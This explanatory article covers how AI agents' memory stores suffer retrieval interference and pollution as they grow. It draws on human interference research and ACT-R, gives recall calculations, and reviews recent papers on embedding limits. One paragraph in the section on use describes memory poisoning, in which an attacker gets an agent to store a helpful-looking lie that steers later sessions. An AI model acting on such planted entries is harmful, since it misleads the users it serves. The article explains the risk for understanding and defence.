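# Retrieval interference and memory pollution in AI agents as their memory stores grow

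## What is an agent's memory store, and how does an entry affect what the agent does?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text containing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps, then writes either an answer or an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Many agents also have a memory store, a collection of text records, called entries, that the agent keeps outside the model and can search in later sessions. For example, a personal assistant may record that its user cannot eat peanuts, and a coding agent may record which command starts a project's tests.

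Two problems can arise as a memory store grows. In retrieval interference, the agent fails to find or use the right entry because other entries compete with it. In memory pollution, the store accumulates entries that can mislead the agent because they are out of date, contradict one another, were wrong from the start, or came from an attacker. Both problems can produce the same wrong answer, and recent studies disagree about which does more damage. Telling them apart requires knowing how an agent stores and retrieves entries.

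### Why agents keep records

A language model can read only the text in its context window, and a session doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent had built up disappears when the session ends.

An agent's whole history can fit in the model's window if the history is short. Gemini 3's window holds one million tokens (words or pieces of words), but Venkatachary (2026) estimates in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of how Gemini personalises its answers, that one user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The system then has to select a small part for the model to read.

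In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish between entries that record facts about the user or the agent's surroundings, logs of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures, which are step-by-step instructions that the agent loads when a similar task comes up. They think a bad entry has the most effect when it is a procedure, because the agent carries out the steps directly, whereas a bad fact only informs its reasoning. When a conversation outgrows the context window or a session ends, an agent may also save a summary of what happened.

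### Writing, retrieval and use

Suppose that in February a user called Dana mentions a new job at Helios Energy while complaining about the trains. The assistant writes an entry: "Dana joined Helios Energy in February."

Dash and colleagues list four events that can trigger such a write: the agent receives an explicit instruction to save something, follows a developer's standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, condenses a long conversation, or turns a finished task into a procedure. Only the explicit instruction dictates the content. In the other cases the model judges what is worth keeping, and it must do so before anyone has asked the question that will need the information. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls this the write-before-query barrier. Dana's assistant left out the trains, so if Dana wants help choosing a flat in June, no search of the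 store will find anything about the commute.

When Dana asks a question in May that depends on the employer, the agent searches its memory store. Agents' search methods come largely from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's context before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, named the technique and used passages from Wikipedia. The search is much the same in an agent's memory store. The main difference, according to *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, Google Cloud's documentation of a memory service for developers, is that RAG's collection is static and external, while a memory store changes with the information the agent gives it. Because the agent writes to the collection it searches, its own omissions and mistakes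 can carry over into later search results.

The search can compare meanings or words. To compare meanings, a separate model turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers (often hundreds or thousands of them) that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The same model embeds the query. Dense retrieval then ranks the entries by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query q and an entry e, each with n numbers,

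cos(q, e) = (q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ) / (|q| × |e|)

where |q| is the length of q, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With only two numbers per text, a query at (3, 4) and an entry at (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An entry at (5, 0) gives 15 / 25 = 0.6 and ranks lower. Only direction counts: doubling every number in an entry's embedding leaves its score where it was.

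Lexical retrieval ranks entries by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. Each query word that an entry contains raises its score. Words that are rare in the store add more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long entries are scored lower. Lexical and dense search fail on different queries. "Who is Dana's employer?" shares almost no words with "Dana joined Helios Energy in February", so a lexical search can match little more than the name, while a dense search can connect "employer" with "joined". Lexical search often does better on an error code or an unusual surname. Google's agent-building kit uses basic keyword matching for memory search by default and offers semantic search as an alternative.

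Either way, the search ranks the entries, and the program passes on only the k highest-ranked ones, called the top-k. Sample code in *How to build AI agents with long-term memory*, a guide on Google's developer forum, sets k to 10. Researchers usually grade the search by recall@k, the share of queries for which the needed entry is among the top k. Recall@10 of 0.9 means that on one query in ten, the needed entry ranked eleventh or lower or was missing from the store.

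In the last stage, use, the program places the top-k entries in the context of the reader, the language model that answers or acts on them. The reader has to work out which entry determines the answer, generally from the text alone. Dash and colleagues add that current agents treat a retrieved entry as trusted knowledge without verifying where it came from, which makes memory poisoning possible. An attacker who once gets an agent to store a helpful-looking lie can influence later sessions without interacting with the agent again.

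A wrong answer can start at any of the stages, so Zhu and colleagues test the agent in three ways to find out which one failed. They first run the agent as built. They then replace its search with an oracle, a procedure that always returns the stored entries holding the answer, along with their competitors, without labeling which is which. Finally, they bypass the store and give the reader the relevant passages of the original conversations. If accuracy jumps with the oracle, retrieval was the weak point. If it jumps only with the original passages, the agent lost or garbled the fact when writing it to the store. The reader causes any errors that remain.

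### A store with six entries

Dana's assistant now has six entries in its memory store. Two are about Dana's employer, one from the old job and one from the new. The table gives invented cosine similarities for two questions that a person might treat as the same.

| Entry | "Where does Dana work?" | "Who is Dana's employer?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana is an analyst at Northgate Bank. | 0.74 | 0.85 |
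| 2. Dana joined Helios Energy in February. | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 3. Dana works from home on Fridays. | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 4. Dana likes to work in cafés. | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 5. Dana's sister is a nurse. | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 6. Dana is vegetarian. | 0.38 | 0.35 |

If k is 2, the reader receives entries 3 and 4 for the question "Where does Dana work?" Both are true and about working, but neither contains the company's name. Entry 2 does, but it ranks third, so the reader doesn't receive it. The reader will either talk about home and cafés or report the employer as unknown.

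For "Who is Dana's employer?", the search now puts the correct entry, entry 2, in the top two, but it ranks entry 1 higher. Entry 1 is a stale entry, one that was once true and has since been superseded. The reader can't tell this from the text, because entry 1 has no date and entry 2 doesn't mention that Dana left the bank. As far as the reader knows, Dana could have two jobs. Whether the answer is correct therefore depends on how the reader handles two sentences that each look like an answer.

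Recall@2 over these two questions is one half, and the second counts as a success even if the reader then names Northgate Bank. Raising k to 3 fixes the first question, but at k = 4 the stale entry is also retrieved.

### Interference without pollution, and the reverse

The first question is a case of retrieval interference, which the stale entry does not cause. If that entry, entry 1, were deleted, all five remaining entries would be true, but entries 3 and 4 would still push the right one out of the top two. A store can therefore become less and less useful to its agent even if no false entry is ever added. Venkatachary lists a similar fault that users would notice, in which someone who asks for all their information on a subject may get only part of it because the system did not retrieve everything relevant.

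Suppose that entry 6 is wrong. Dana is not vegetarian but once ordered a vegetarian meal for a colleague, and the assistant recorded the preference as Dana's own. When Dana asks for a restaurant booking, retrieval correctly ranks entry 6 first, and the assistant books the wrong sort of restaurant. The store has no correct entry about Dana's diet to compete with entry 6, so this is pollution without interference, and it could happen even if entry 6 were the only entry. Venkatachary gives a similar example, in which Gemini might infer from a receipt for concert tickets that a user enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother.

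Pollution is a property of the store and may have no effect for months, as with entry 1 whenever Dana asks about dinner, whereas interference happens on a particular query. Both occur when a polluting entry is also the competitor, as when the reader answers the second question with Northgate Bank. Zhu and colleagues, however, reserve "interference" for competition among facts that have not changed. They count an answer with a superseded value as a failure of "revision", because if facts in the world never changed, revision failures would disappear but interference would remain. This distinction is useful for studying what a growing store does by itself, but it matters less to Dana, who gets a wrong answer either way.

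### Memory in current products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now offer some form of memory that a model rewrites outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT, called "dreaming", that draws on many past conversations and can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Anthropic has a process of the same name for developers' agents. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a store accumulates "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries" over many sessions. A dream reads the store and up to 100 session transcripts, then writes a new, reorganised store and leaves the old one unchanged. Google's Memory Bank extracts facts from conversations, in the background if the developer chooses. According to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, it then checks those facts against existing memories for duplication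 and contradiction, and updates or deletes old memories where needed. In the Gemini app, users can view and correct a summary of what the system has gathered about them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

The products differ more in how the model retrieves its memories. Memory Bank can return either the entries most similar to the current conversation or all of them. Anthropic's developer stores, which hold up to 10,000 memories each, appear to the agent as a directory of text files. The agent reads these with ordinary file tools, so the model sees only the entries in the files it opens. Findings about cosine similarity apply directly to systems that retrieve entries by similarity, but only loosely to those where the agent chooses which files to open. Stale entries are a hazard in both kinds of system.

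OpenAI's own tests give a rough idea of how much the rewriting helps. On questions whose right answer depends on the passage of time, ChatGPT's success rate was 9.4% in 2024, according to a company figure quoted in *Supersede* (Patel, 2026). Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* puts the rate at 52.2% in 2025 and 75.1% in 2026. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8% from 2025 to 2026. The new system still fails on about a quarter of the time-dependent questions.

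## What does research on human memory say about interference?

Dana's old job outranked the new one because both entries matched the same question. Psychologists have studied this kind of competition in human memory since the 1890s, and they distinguish two forms. In proactive interference, older material obstructs the recall of newer material, as when someone who has just moved house gives the old postcode. Retroactive interference is the reverse, as when the same person a few years later remembers the new postcode but not the old one. Agents make mistakes that look similar, but people forget for several reasons, and only some of them can apply to text in a database.

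### Older and newer memories

John Bergström, who seems to have run the first experiments on interference, timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card. He then changed where each pile went, reshuffled the deck and had them sort it again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people kept putting cards where the old piles had been. A second deck with different pictures took hardly any longer than the first, so tiredness wasn't the cause. MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, a history of the field, quotes Bergström's conclusion that the old associations were "still persisting". The slowdown shrank as the gap between the two sorts grew from 3 seconds to 8 minutes.

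Most researchers of the next half-century studied retroactive interference. Benton Underwood's 1957 paper *Interference and Forgetting* turned their attention back to proactive interference. In one experiment of the period, people learned ten pairs of adjectives until they got eight right, tried to recall them two days later, and then did the same with further lists. They recalled close to 70% of the first list and 25% of the last. Underwood also compared published studies and found that people forgot more if they had learned more lists beforehand. Laboratories had been using the same volunteers repeatedly, so the standard forgetting curves partly reflected interference from earlier lists. Underwood estimated that someone who had learned no earlier lists would forget only about a quarter of a list over one day.

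The retroactive experiments show that the kind of new material affects recall. In 1920 Edward Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three more minutes on another task. According to MacLeod, recall of the first set was considerably worse only when the second task was studying more four-digit numbers. Multiplying numbers, reading prose and studying poetry impaired recall much less. Other laboratories found interference from dissimilar material, and Robinson came to doubt that anyone could measure similarity well enough to settle the question.

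Memories also seem to survive interference. In Rosa Heine's 1914 experiments, retroactive interference was strong when people had to recall the original syllables, but it never appeared when they only had to recognise them. This is the result we would expect if the syllables were still in memory but hard to retrieve.

### Cue overload

Interference builds up within minutes. In a common procedure, people see a few items, do a distracting task for some seconds and then try to recall them. Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood ran three such trials in a row in 1962, with different delays. As the delay grew, recall levelled off at 99% on the first trial but at 58% by the third. Recall jumps back up, however, if the items on the first few trials are all animals and those on the next are trees. Psychologists call this release from proactive interference, and numerous studies have found it, according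 to *Buildup and release from proactive interference* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2020).

Olga and Michael Watkins explained both effects in 1975 with cue overload, the principle that a cue becomes less effective at retrieving any one item as more items are attached to it. With three animals per trial, the cue "animal" is attached to three words after the first trial and nine after the third. When the category then changes to trees, the new cue "tree" is attached to only three words.

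The explanation implies that a better cue should improve recall even if the memories themselves don't change. *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory* (Mercer) cites evidence that people who had switched from learning wildflower names to learning garden flower names recalled more when they were given the narrower category as a cue at recall. The cue came too late to affect how they had learned the words, so it must have improved their search of memory.

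A rival account is that people forget because their surroundings and state of mind have changed since they learned the material. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) found a result that is difficult to explain by changing context alone, and they attribute the interference to the information stored in memory about the studied material.

### The fan effect and the ACT-R equations

The psychologist John Anderson measured the effect of sharing a cue more precisely in 1974. Participants memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences, a number Anderson called the fan. The participants practised until they could recall everything, then judged as fast as they could whether they had studied a given sentence. The unstudied sentences recombined familiar people and places. The ACT-R Tutorial's *Unit 5* (2005) gives the average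 response times for the participants and for a computer model.

| Fan of both person and place | Studied sentences: people | Studied sentences: model | False sentences: people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.111 s | 1.084 s | 1.197 s |
| 2 | 1.198 s | 1.212 s | 1.356 s |
| 3 | 1.357 s | 1.339 s | 1.465 s |

People took about a quarter of a second longer to recognise a sentence when its person and place each appeared in three sentences. They made few errors. In *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, Anderson (1983) attributes these errors to haste, since people usually corrected themselves at once. So the extra facts slowed people down but didn't make them forget the right one.

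The computer model comes from ACT-R, a theory of human thought that Anderson and others have turned into software. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, describes human knowledge as a large database from which activation selects what suits the present context. Each stored fact i has an activation Aᵢ, and more active facts come to mind faster and more reliably. Leaving out random noise,

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

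Bᵢ = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Bᵢ depends on the fact's past uses, where t₁ to tₙ are the times since each of the n uses and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. The sum runs over the cues j that the person has in mind, here the lawyer and the park. Wⱼ is the attention given to cue j, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its link to the fact. S is a constant that sets how strong a link can be. The time to retrieve the fact is F × e^(−Aᵢ), where F is another constant.

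Suppose S is 1.6, as in the tutorial, and a cue's fan rises from 1 to 3. Then Sⱼᵢ falls by about 1.10, from 1.6 to 1.6 − ln 3 = 0.50. If two cues share attention equally, each Wⱼ is 0.5, so tripling the fan of one cue lowers the activation by 0.55. Tripling both fans lowers it by 1.10 and triples the retrieval time. With Bᵢ at 0 and F at 0.63 seconds, the time rises from 0.13 to 0.38 seconds.

The tutorial's software adds one to every fan, because it counts each concept as linked to itself. Going from one sentence to three then raises the fan from 2 to 4, and retrieval time only doubles, from 0.25 to 0.51 seconds. The model column in the table uses this version and adds 0.83 seconds for reading and pressing a key. Such variations are common. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider, says that important parts of the theory, including the treatment of decay, change from one source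 to another without explanation.

The same ACT-R equation includes decay over time. For a fact that someone has used once, Bᵢ is −0.5 × ln t, so a ninefold increase in its age, such as from one day to nine, lowers its activation by 1.10, as much as tripling the fan of both cues.

Extra facts about a subject don't always slow retrieval. If they did, experts would be the slowest people to answer questions about their own subject, a problem Anderson calls the paradox of the expert. People took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, although they presumably knew far more about Kennedy. Practice explains part of this. In another of Anderson's experiments, a fact that received half of all the practice on its cue was retrieved about equally fast whether the cue had one other fact linked to it or three. A cue's activation seems to divide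 according to the relative strength of its links, so a well-practised fact can keep its share as other facts are added.

### Retrieval-induced forgetting

Practising one memory can make a related one harder to recall. Michael Anderson, who is not the Anderson who ran the fan experiments, tested this with two colleagues in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994). In the first experiment, 36 students studied eight categories of six words, such as "Fruit: orange". They then practised recalling half the words from half the categories, three times each, with the category and the word's first two letters as a hint. Twenty minutes later they tried to recall all the words.

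Students recalled 73.6% of the practised words and 48.4% of the words in categories that they had not practised at all. They recalled only 37.5% of the unpractised words in practised categories. So retrieving "banana" made "orange" harder to recall than if the student had practised no fruit.

A simple theory of competition, the ratio rule, seems to explain this, but another of its predictions failed. Under this rule, the chance of recalling "orange" from "fruit" is the strength of that link divided by the total strength of all links to "fruit". If six fruits each have strength 1, the chance is one in six, and doubling the strength of three others cuts it to one in nine. The rule also predicts that recall of words typical of their category should fall by no greater a proportion than recall of unusual ones. But recall of typical words fell by 28%, from 56.0% to 40.3%, while recall of unusual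 ones fell by 15%, from 41.0% to 34.7%.

The authors concluded that the brain suppresses competing words while it retrieves the practised one. Typical words compete hardest, so they would need the most suppression. The loss also remained in a second experiment, which ruled out the possibility that saying the practised words first interferes with recalling the rest. Some psychologists still think competition can explain the results without suppression. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that the forgetting can last a week but disappears if people see the unpractised items again from time to time during practice.

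### Why people forget

Until the 1930s most psychologists assumed that memories fade with disuse. John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach challenged this in 1924 with two students who lived in the laboratory and learned lists at various times of the day and night. The students forgot far less over a period of sleep than over the same period awake. In 1932 John McGeoch argued that what happens during a period of time causes forgetting, not the passage of time itself. MacLeod agrees and calls interference probably the principal cause of forgetting.

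The sleep result is weaker evidence than it looks, because sleep may also strengthen new memories directly. Researchers also can't cleanly isolate the effect of interference, since people can't spend a day with nothing happening to them. Wixted (2004) notes that decay, once almost universally rejected, is again considered a possible contributor to forgetting.

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), John Anderson and Schooler considered how forgetting might be useful. They argued that any system with a huge stock of memories has to make some easier to reach than others, and should favour those it is most likely to need now. If p is the probability that a memory is needed, G the gain from retrieving it and C the cost of considering it, the system should stop searching once C exceeds p × G.

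Anderson and Schooler tested the idea on three records of everyday demands on memory: words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults spoke to children, and the senders of nearly five years of Anderson's email. For each, they calculated how the chance of a word or name appearing on a given day depended on how often and how recently it had appeared before. The chance fell with time along a power function, as human memory does. In Hermann Ebbinghaus's data from 1885, relearning a list after T hours saved about 47.56 × T^(−0.126) per cent of the original effort. That gives 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days, so most of the loss comes early. A memory that lost a constant fraction each hour would follow an exponential curve, which doesn't fit the data. They concluded that people forget information at roughly the rate at which it becomes less likely to be needed.

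### What carries over to a memory store

Retrieval-induced forgetting applies to an ordinary memory store only as a metaphor. A search for Dana's employer reads the entries without changing any embeddings, so it can't weaken the neighbours of the entry it finds. A developer could create a similar effect by programming the store to raise an entry's score each time the agent retrieves it. Frequently retrieved entries would then push others out of the top-k, but that would follow from the scoring rule and needs no evidence from psychology.

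Decay has no counterpart either, because stored text does not fade and cosine similarity has no term like Bᵢ. Time alone has no effect on a memory store, a condition that McGeoch's opponents could never arrange. If a query easily finds an entry in March but misses it in September, and nobody has changed the entry or the search method, then other entries must have interfered.

This makes stores worse than people, in whom interference from old material can fade with time. Bergström's old piles interfered less within minutes, and Mercer similarly found that people made more errors over words from the trial just before than over words from earlier trials. Dana's entry about Northgate Bank will still score 0.85 next year unless a developer adds a rule that lowers the scores of old entries. Both proactive and retroactive interference occur in a store, and which one occurs depends only on the question.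 The old job competes when Dana asks about the present employer (proactive), and the new job competes when Dana asks who the employer was in January (retroactive).

Cue overload, by contrast, predicts that a query, which acts as a cue, can become less discriminating as more entries match it. "Where does Dana work?" failed because entries about home and cafés also matched, and "Who is Dana's employer?" worked better, just as "garden flowers" did. If the parallel holds, a thousand new entries about train times should do little harm to a search for Dana's job, while three more about Dana's working habits could do a lot. Rewording a query can also recover an entry that seemed lost. Whether embeddings keep unrelated entries from interfering in a large store depends on their geometry, which some researchers have found to produce human-like forgetting curves.

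In ACT-R, however, a new fact about the lawyer weakens the link from "lawyer" to every older fact, whereas a new entry in dense retrieval doesn't change the other entries' scores and can only outrank them. The right entry is therefore retrieved as usual until enough new entries outrank it to move it out of the top k, and then it isn't retrieved at all. People in the fan experiments, by contrast, slowed down gradually and still answered correctly.

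Lexical retrieval comes closer to ACT-R. In its simplest form, it gives a query word a weight of ln(N/n), where N is the number of entries in the store and n is the number that contain the word. This equals ln N − ln n, which has the same form as S − ln(fan). If the number of entries containing a word rises from one to three while N stays the same, the word's weight falls by 1.10, as in the worked example. BM25 uses a slightly different formula, but a word's weight still falls as more entries contain it.

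Repetition strengthens a person's memory of a fact, but an agent that records the same fact five times may instead have five entries competing for places in the top-k results. The copies crowd out other useful entries if the fact is current, and can crowd out the correction if it is stale.

Anderson and Schooler's argument does apply as advice to designers. An agent that can pass on only k entries should choose those it is most likely to need, and past use may help to predict which those are. For this reason, some developers base their forgetting policies on human forgetting. But the rule multiplies p, the probability that an entry is needed, by G, the value of the goal it serves, so a rarely needed entry can still be worth keeping. An assistant may need the entry about a peanut allergy only twice a year, and a policy based on frequency alone would delete it.

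An agent's store can hold a hundred entries about one person after a few weeks of ordinary use. Human experiments typically use fans of only 1 to 4, so they can't supply the numbers for stores that large. In *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues worked out what the theory predicts for larger fans. With the tutorial's settings and no noise, the model drops from perfect accuracy to guessing at a fan of 4. With noise added, accuracy on studied pairs declines gradually, and under some settings it falls to nearly zero before guessing brings it back to 50%. Nobody has checked these predictions on people at large fans, and doing so would be hard because a fan of 100 requires at least 20,000 pairs, which would take a volunteer between 11 and 33 hours to study.

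## Why does similarity search miss more as entries are added?

Researchers can fill a memory store with far more entries than a volunteer could memorise, so they can test searches among thousands of competing entries. A short calculation predicts much of the result. Each new entry has some probability of outranking the one the agent needs, and even a very small probability can make the search unreliable if the store grows large enough.

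### Counting the competitors

Take one query and the one entry that answers it, the target. In dense retrieval, a new entry harms the target only by outranking it. Suppose each new entry has a small chance p of doing so, independently of the others. After N additions, the number of entries ranked above the target roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean Np. The chance that exactly j entries outrank it is

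P(j) = e^(−Np) × (Np)^j / j!

The agent receives the target if fewer than k entries outrank it, so recall@k is P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k − 1). The table gives the results for p = 0.001, meaning one new entry in a thousand outranks the target.

| Entries added | Average number above the target | Target ranks first | Target in top 5 | Target in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
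| 2,000 | 2 | 14% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 44% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 3% | 46% |

An agent that reads the five top-ranked entries would seem to have an almost perfect memory at 1,000 entries and an almost useless one at 10,000, even if every entry were true and the search method stayed the same. A developer who measured only recall@5 at 1,000 entries would get no warning. The share of targets ranked first would be a better early sign, because it has already fallen to 37% at that size.

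Reading more entries helps, but k has to grow almost as fast as the store. At 10,000 entries, k = 20 restores recall to 99.7%. At 100,000, about 100 entries outrank the target, and the reader would need about 125 entries to have a 99% chance of receiving it. Better embeddings also help by lowering p, and halving p has the same effect as halving the number of additions.

In real stores, p varies between queries and isn't independent across entries. Some queries contain a rare name that almost nothing else matches, and others are as vague as "Where does Dana work?" Suppose p is zero for half of the queries and 0.002 for the rest. The average is still 0.001, but at 10,000 entries recall@5 is 50% instead of 3%, because the queries with a p of zero never fail. If p instead ranges evenly over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in the store's size makes about the same additional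 share of queries fail. Average recall then falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the store's size, much more gradually than in the table.

Agents tend to write entries in bursts, so new entries aren't independent of each other. One long conversation about Dana's working habits might add ten entries that all outrank the target.

### Can p be zero?

A memory store could grow forever without harm if no other entry could ever outrank the target. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that a broad class of memories that search by meaning cannot meet this condition. They work at Sentra and declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs.

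Forgetting follows from two of the paper's five assumptions. One is that an entry's score rises with the inner product of its vector and the query's, as in dense retrieval. The other is that meanings fill the space around almost any entry smoothly: the share of all possible entries within a small distance r of it is roughly proportional to r^d, where d is the number of directions in which meanings vary locally. That share is never zero, though it can be tiny. Of the remaining three assumptions, one concerns false recall. The other two are that only meaning affects relevance and that the embedding model compresses meaning as well as its budget allows. Together they imply a limit on how many dimensions the model can usefully fill, however long its vectors are.

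The chance that the target survives is then

R = exp(−μΛ)

where μ is the share of new entries that land close enough to compete with the target, and Λ is the expected number of new entries so far. This is P(0) from the calculation above, with μ in place of p and Λ in place of N. A μ of 0.001 and 1,000 new entries again give 37%. As Λ grows without limit, R approaches zero. The formula treats the target as forgotten once a single competitor arrives. An agent that reads ten entries will hold out longer, but for any fixed k the recall still approaches zero in the end.

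The theorem does not give a rate of decline. In the authors' words, it bounds "the existence of these phenomena, not their magnitude". If μ were one in a billion, the target would still rank first 99.999% of the time in a store of 10,000 entries, and the eventual decline would have no practical importance. The proof also requires competitors to keep arriving forever.

The proof by Barman and colleagues doesn't cover lookup by exact key, either. If Dana's assistant keeps a field named "employer", reading that field can't return an entry about cafés. The proof also excludes systems that add a separate verifier to check what the search returns. A verifier helps in fewer cases than a key, because it can reject a wrong entry among the top ten but can't recover the right one if the search ranked it fiftieth.

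A minimum similarity score can fail to keep out competing entries, as the paper's result on false recall shows. People who study "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. If the vector for "sleep" is a weighted average of the vectors for the studied words, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. Any threshold low enough to accept all the studied words must then accept "sleep" too. With 24 published word lists and an embedding model called BGE-large, a threshold that rejected every unrelated word still accepted 58.3% of lures like "sleep". People accept about 55%, while a language model given the list rejected them all.

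### Five kinds of memory

The same paper reports the effect of adding competitors to five kinds of memory. For some, it fits a curve proportional to t^(−b) to the share of facts still retrieved after t days, so a larger b means faster forgetting. It gives b for people as about 0.5.

| Kind of memory | Result as competitors increased |
|---|---|
| Vector search with BGE-large | b rose from below 0.01 with no competitors to 0.44 with 10,000 |
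| Graph with links between similar entries | b reached 0.48 with 10,000 |
| Facts listed in the context window of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model | Almost perfect below 100 competing facts, almost zero from 200 |
| Facts in Qwen2.5-7B's weights | Accuracy of 100% on questions with fewer than 50 similar sentences in a Wikipedia sample, 11% with more than 1,000 |
| BM25 search over files, with a language model reranking the results | b stayed at zero |

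BM25 search agreed with vector search on only 15.5% of queries, and the authors conclude that it avoided interference at the expense of usefulness. But they measured usefulness by agreement with vector search, so the result can't show which method was right when the two disagreed. The context-window result tests the reader model rather than the search. That model, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small one from 2024, so its collapse at around 120 competing facts is a poor guide to where a current model would fail.

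The values of b are hard to apply to an agent. The authors made each query by adding random noise to the target's embedding, with more noise for older facts, and they also lowered the scores of older facts. An ordinary memory store does neither. At any given moment, its old and new entries compete with the same pool of entries, so the calculation above predicts no difference between them. The authors also tuned the rate of decay until b matched their earlier result, and they acknowledge that the absolute value of b partly results from this tuning.

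That earlier result comes from another Sentra paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation of 1,000 facts stored over 30 days, b was about 0.009 with an age penalty alone and 0.460 when 10,000 distractors were added. The authors conclude that crowding, rather than time, produces forgetting. The comparison does show that competitors are necessary, since an entry with a lower score is still retrieved if nothing else can outrank it. But the age penalty seems to have been necessary too. In another test, which stored each fact three times among sentences from Wikipedia, retrieval was at its ceiling until they added noise.

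### How many dimensions protect a search?

With more dimensions, fewer entries resemble a query by chance. A random direction lies within 60° of a given one (a cosine similarity above 0.5) 25% of the time in three dimensions, 6% of the time in ten, and about once in 20 million times in a hundred.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* tests this with BGE-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. When the authors compressed the embeddings to 64 dimensions, b rose to 0.161 with 40,000 distractors from the same articles as the targets. At 128 dimensions it never exceeded 0.020, and at 256 or more it stayed below 0.004 however many distractors they added.

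They nevertheless think that current embedding models are vulnerable, because most of the variation between texts lies along a few directions. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the effective number of dimensions is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which equals 10 when ten directions share the variance equally. They calculated an effective number of about 16 for each of three models, which have 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions.

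The two papers disagree on this point. *The Price of Meaning* gets 158 for BGE-large with the same formula and attributes the lower figure to a compression step before the earlier measurement. It argues that the figure that governs interference is a local estimate of about 11. The retrieval results also conflict. BGE-large at its full 1,024 dimensions was nearly immune in the earlier paper but reached a b of 0.44 in the later one, possibly because the later test used more than three times as much noise. MiniLM, which has 384 dimensions, failed completely once each target had 20 distractors from its own article. So embeddings can be vulnerable, but neither paper gives a forgetting rate that a developer could apply to a real store.

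The evidence on whether longer vectors would help is even weaker. Barman and colleagues lengthened BGE-large's vectors by appending zeros, which can't change the cosine similarity between texts. According to the paper's text, b stayed near 0.31, but the results table lists 0.831 for the original vectors and 0.308 after padding to 4,096 dimensions. The artificial noise may explain the drop, since padding would move most of it into the added dimensions, where every entry is zero. The test can't show how a model whose extra dimensions carried information would perform.

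Averaging similar embeddings to shrink the store can make the problem worse. In the earlier paper, merging neighbouring embeddings in a task with 100 image categories saved 62.5% of the space but increased the loss on previously learned categories from 0.100 to 0.394.

### A limit on sets of entries

Another limit on embeddings concerns queries that need several entries at once. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of n documents in which, for every possible set of k documents, some query should return exactly that set. All vectors have length 1, and every wanted document must outscore every unwanted one by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

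d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof counts how many queries fit in the space. Any two different sets of k documents each contain a document that the other lacks, say i in the first and j in the second. The query for the first set must score i above j by 2γ, and the query for the second must score j above i by 2γ, so the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Since volume grows with the dth power of the radius, at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit, and there must be one for each of the C(n, k) sets.

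With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of 2, 52 for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so the limit could matter for queries that need hundreds of documents in arbitrary combinations. The number needed can also be higher than the minimum. Adjusting the vectors directly, without a language model, took about 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, compared with the formula's minimum of 4.

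For a single fact, though, k is 1 and C(n, 1) is n, so the formula requires only log 1,000,000 / log 11, or six dimensions, for a million documents. Without the required gap between scores, two dimensions would be enough, because the documents could be arranged around a circle and a query pointing straight at any one of them would rank it first. The theorem therefore can't explain why an agent with 1,024-dimensional embeddings fails to find Dana's employer. A query vector that would return the right entry almost certainly exists, but the embedding model doesn't turn Dana's question into that vector.

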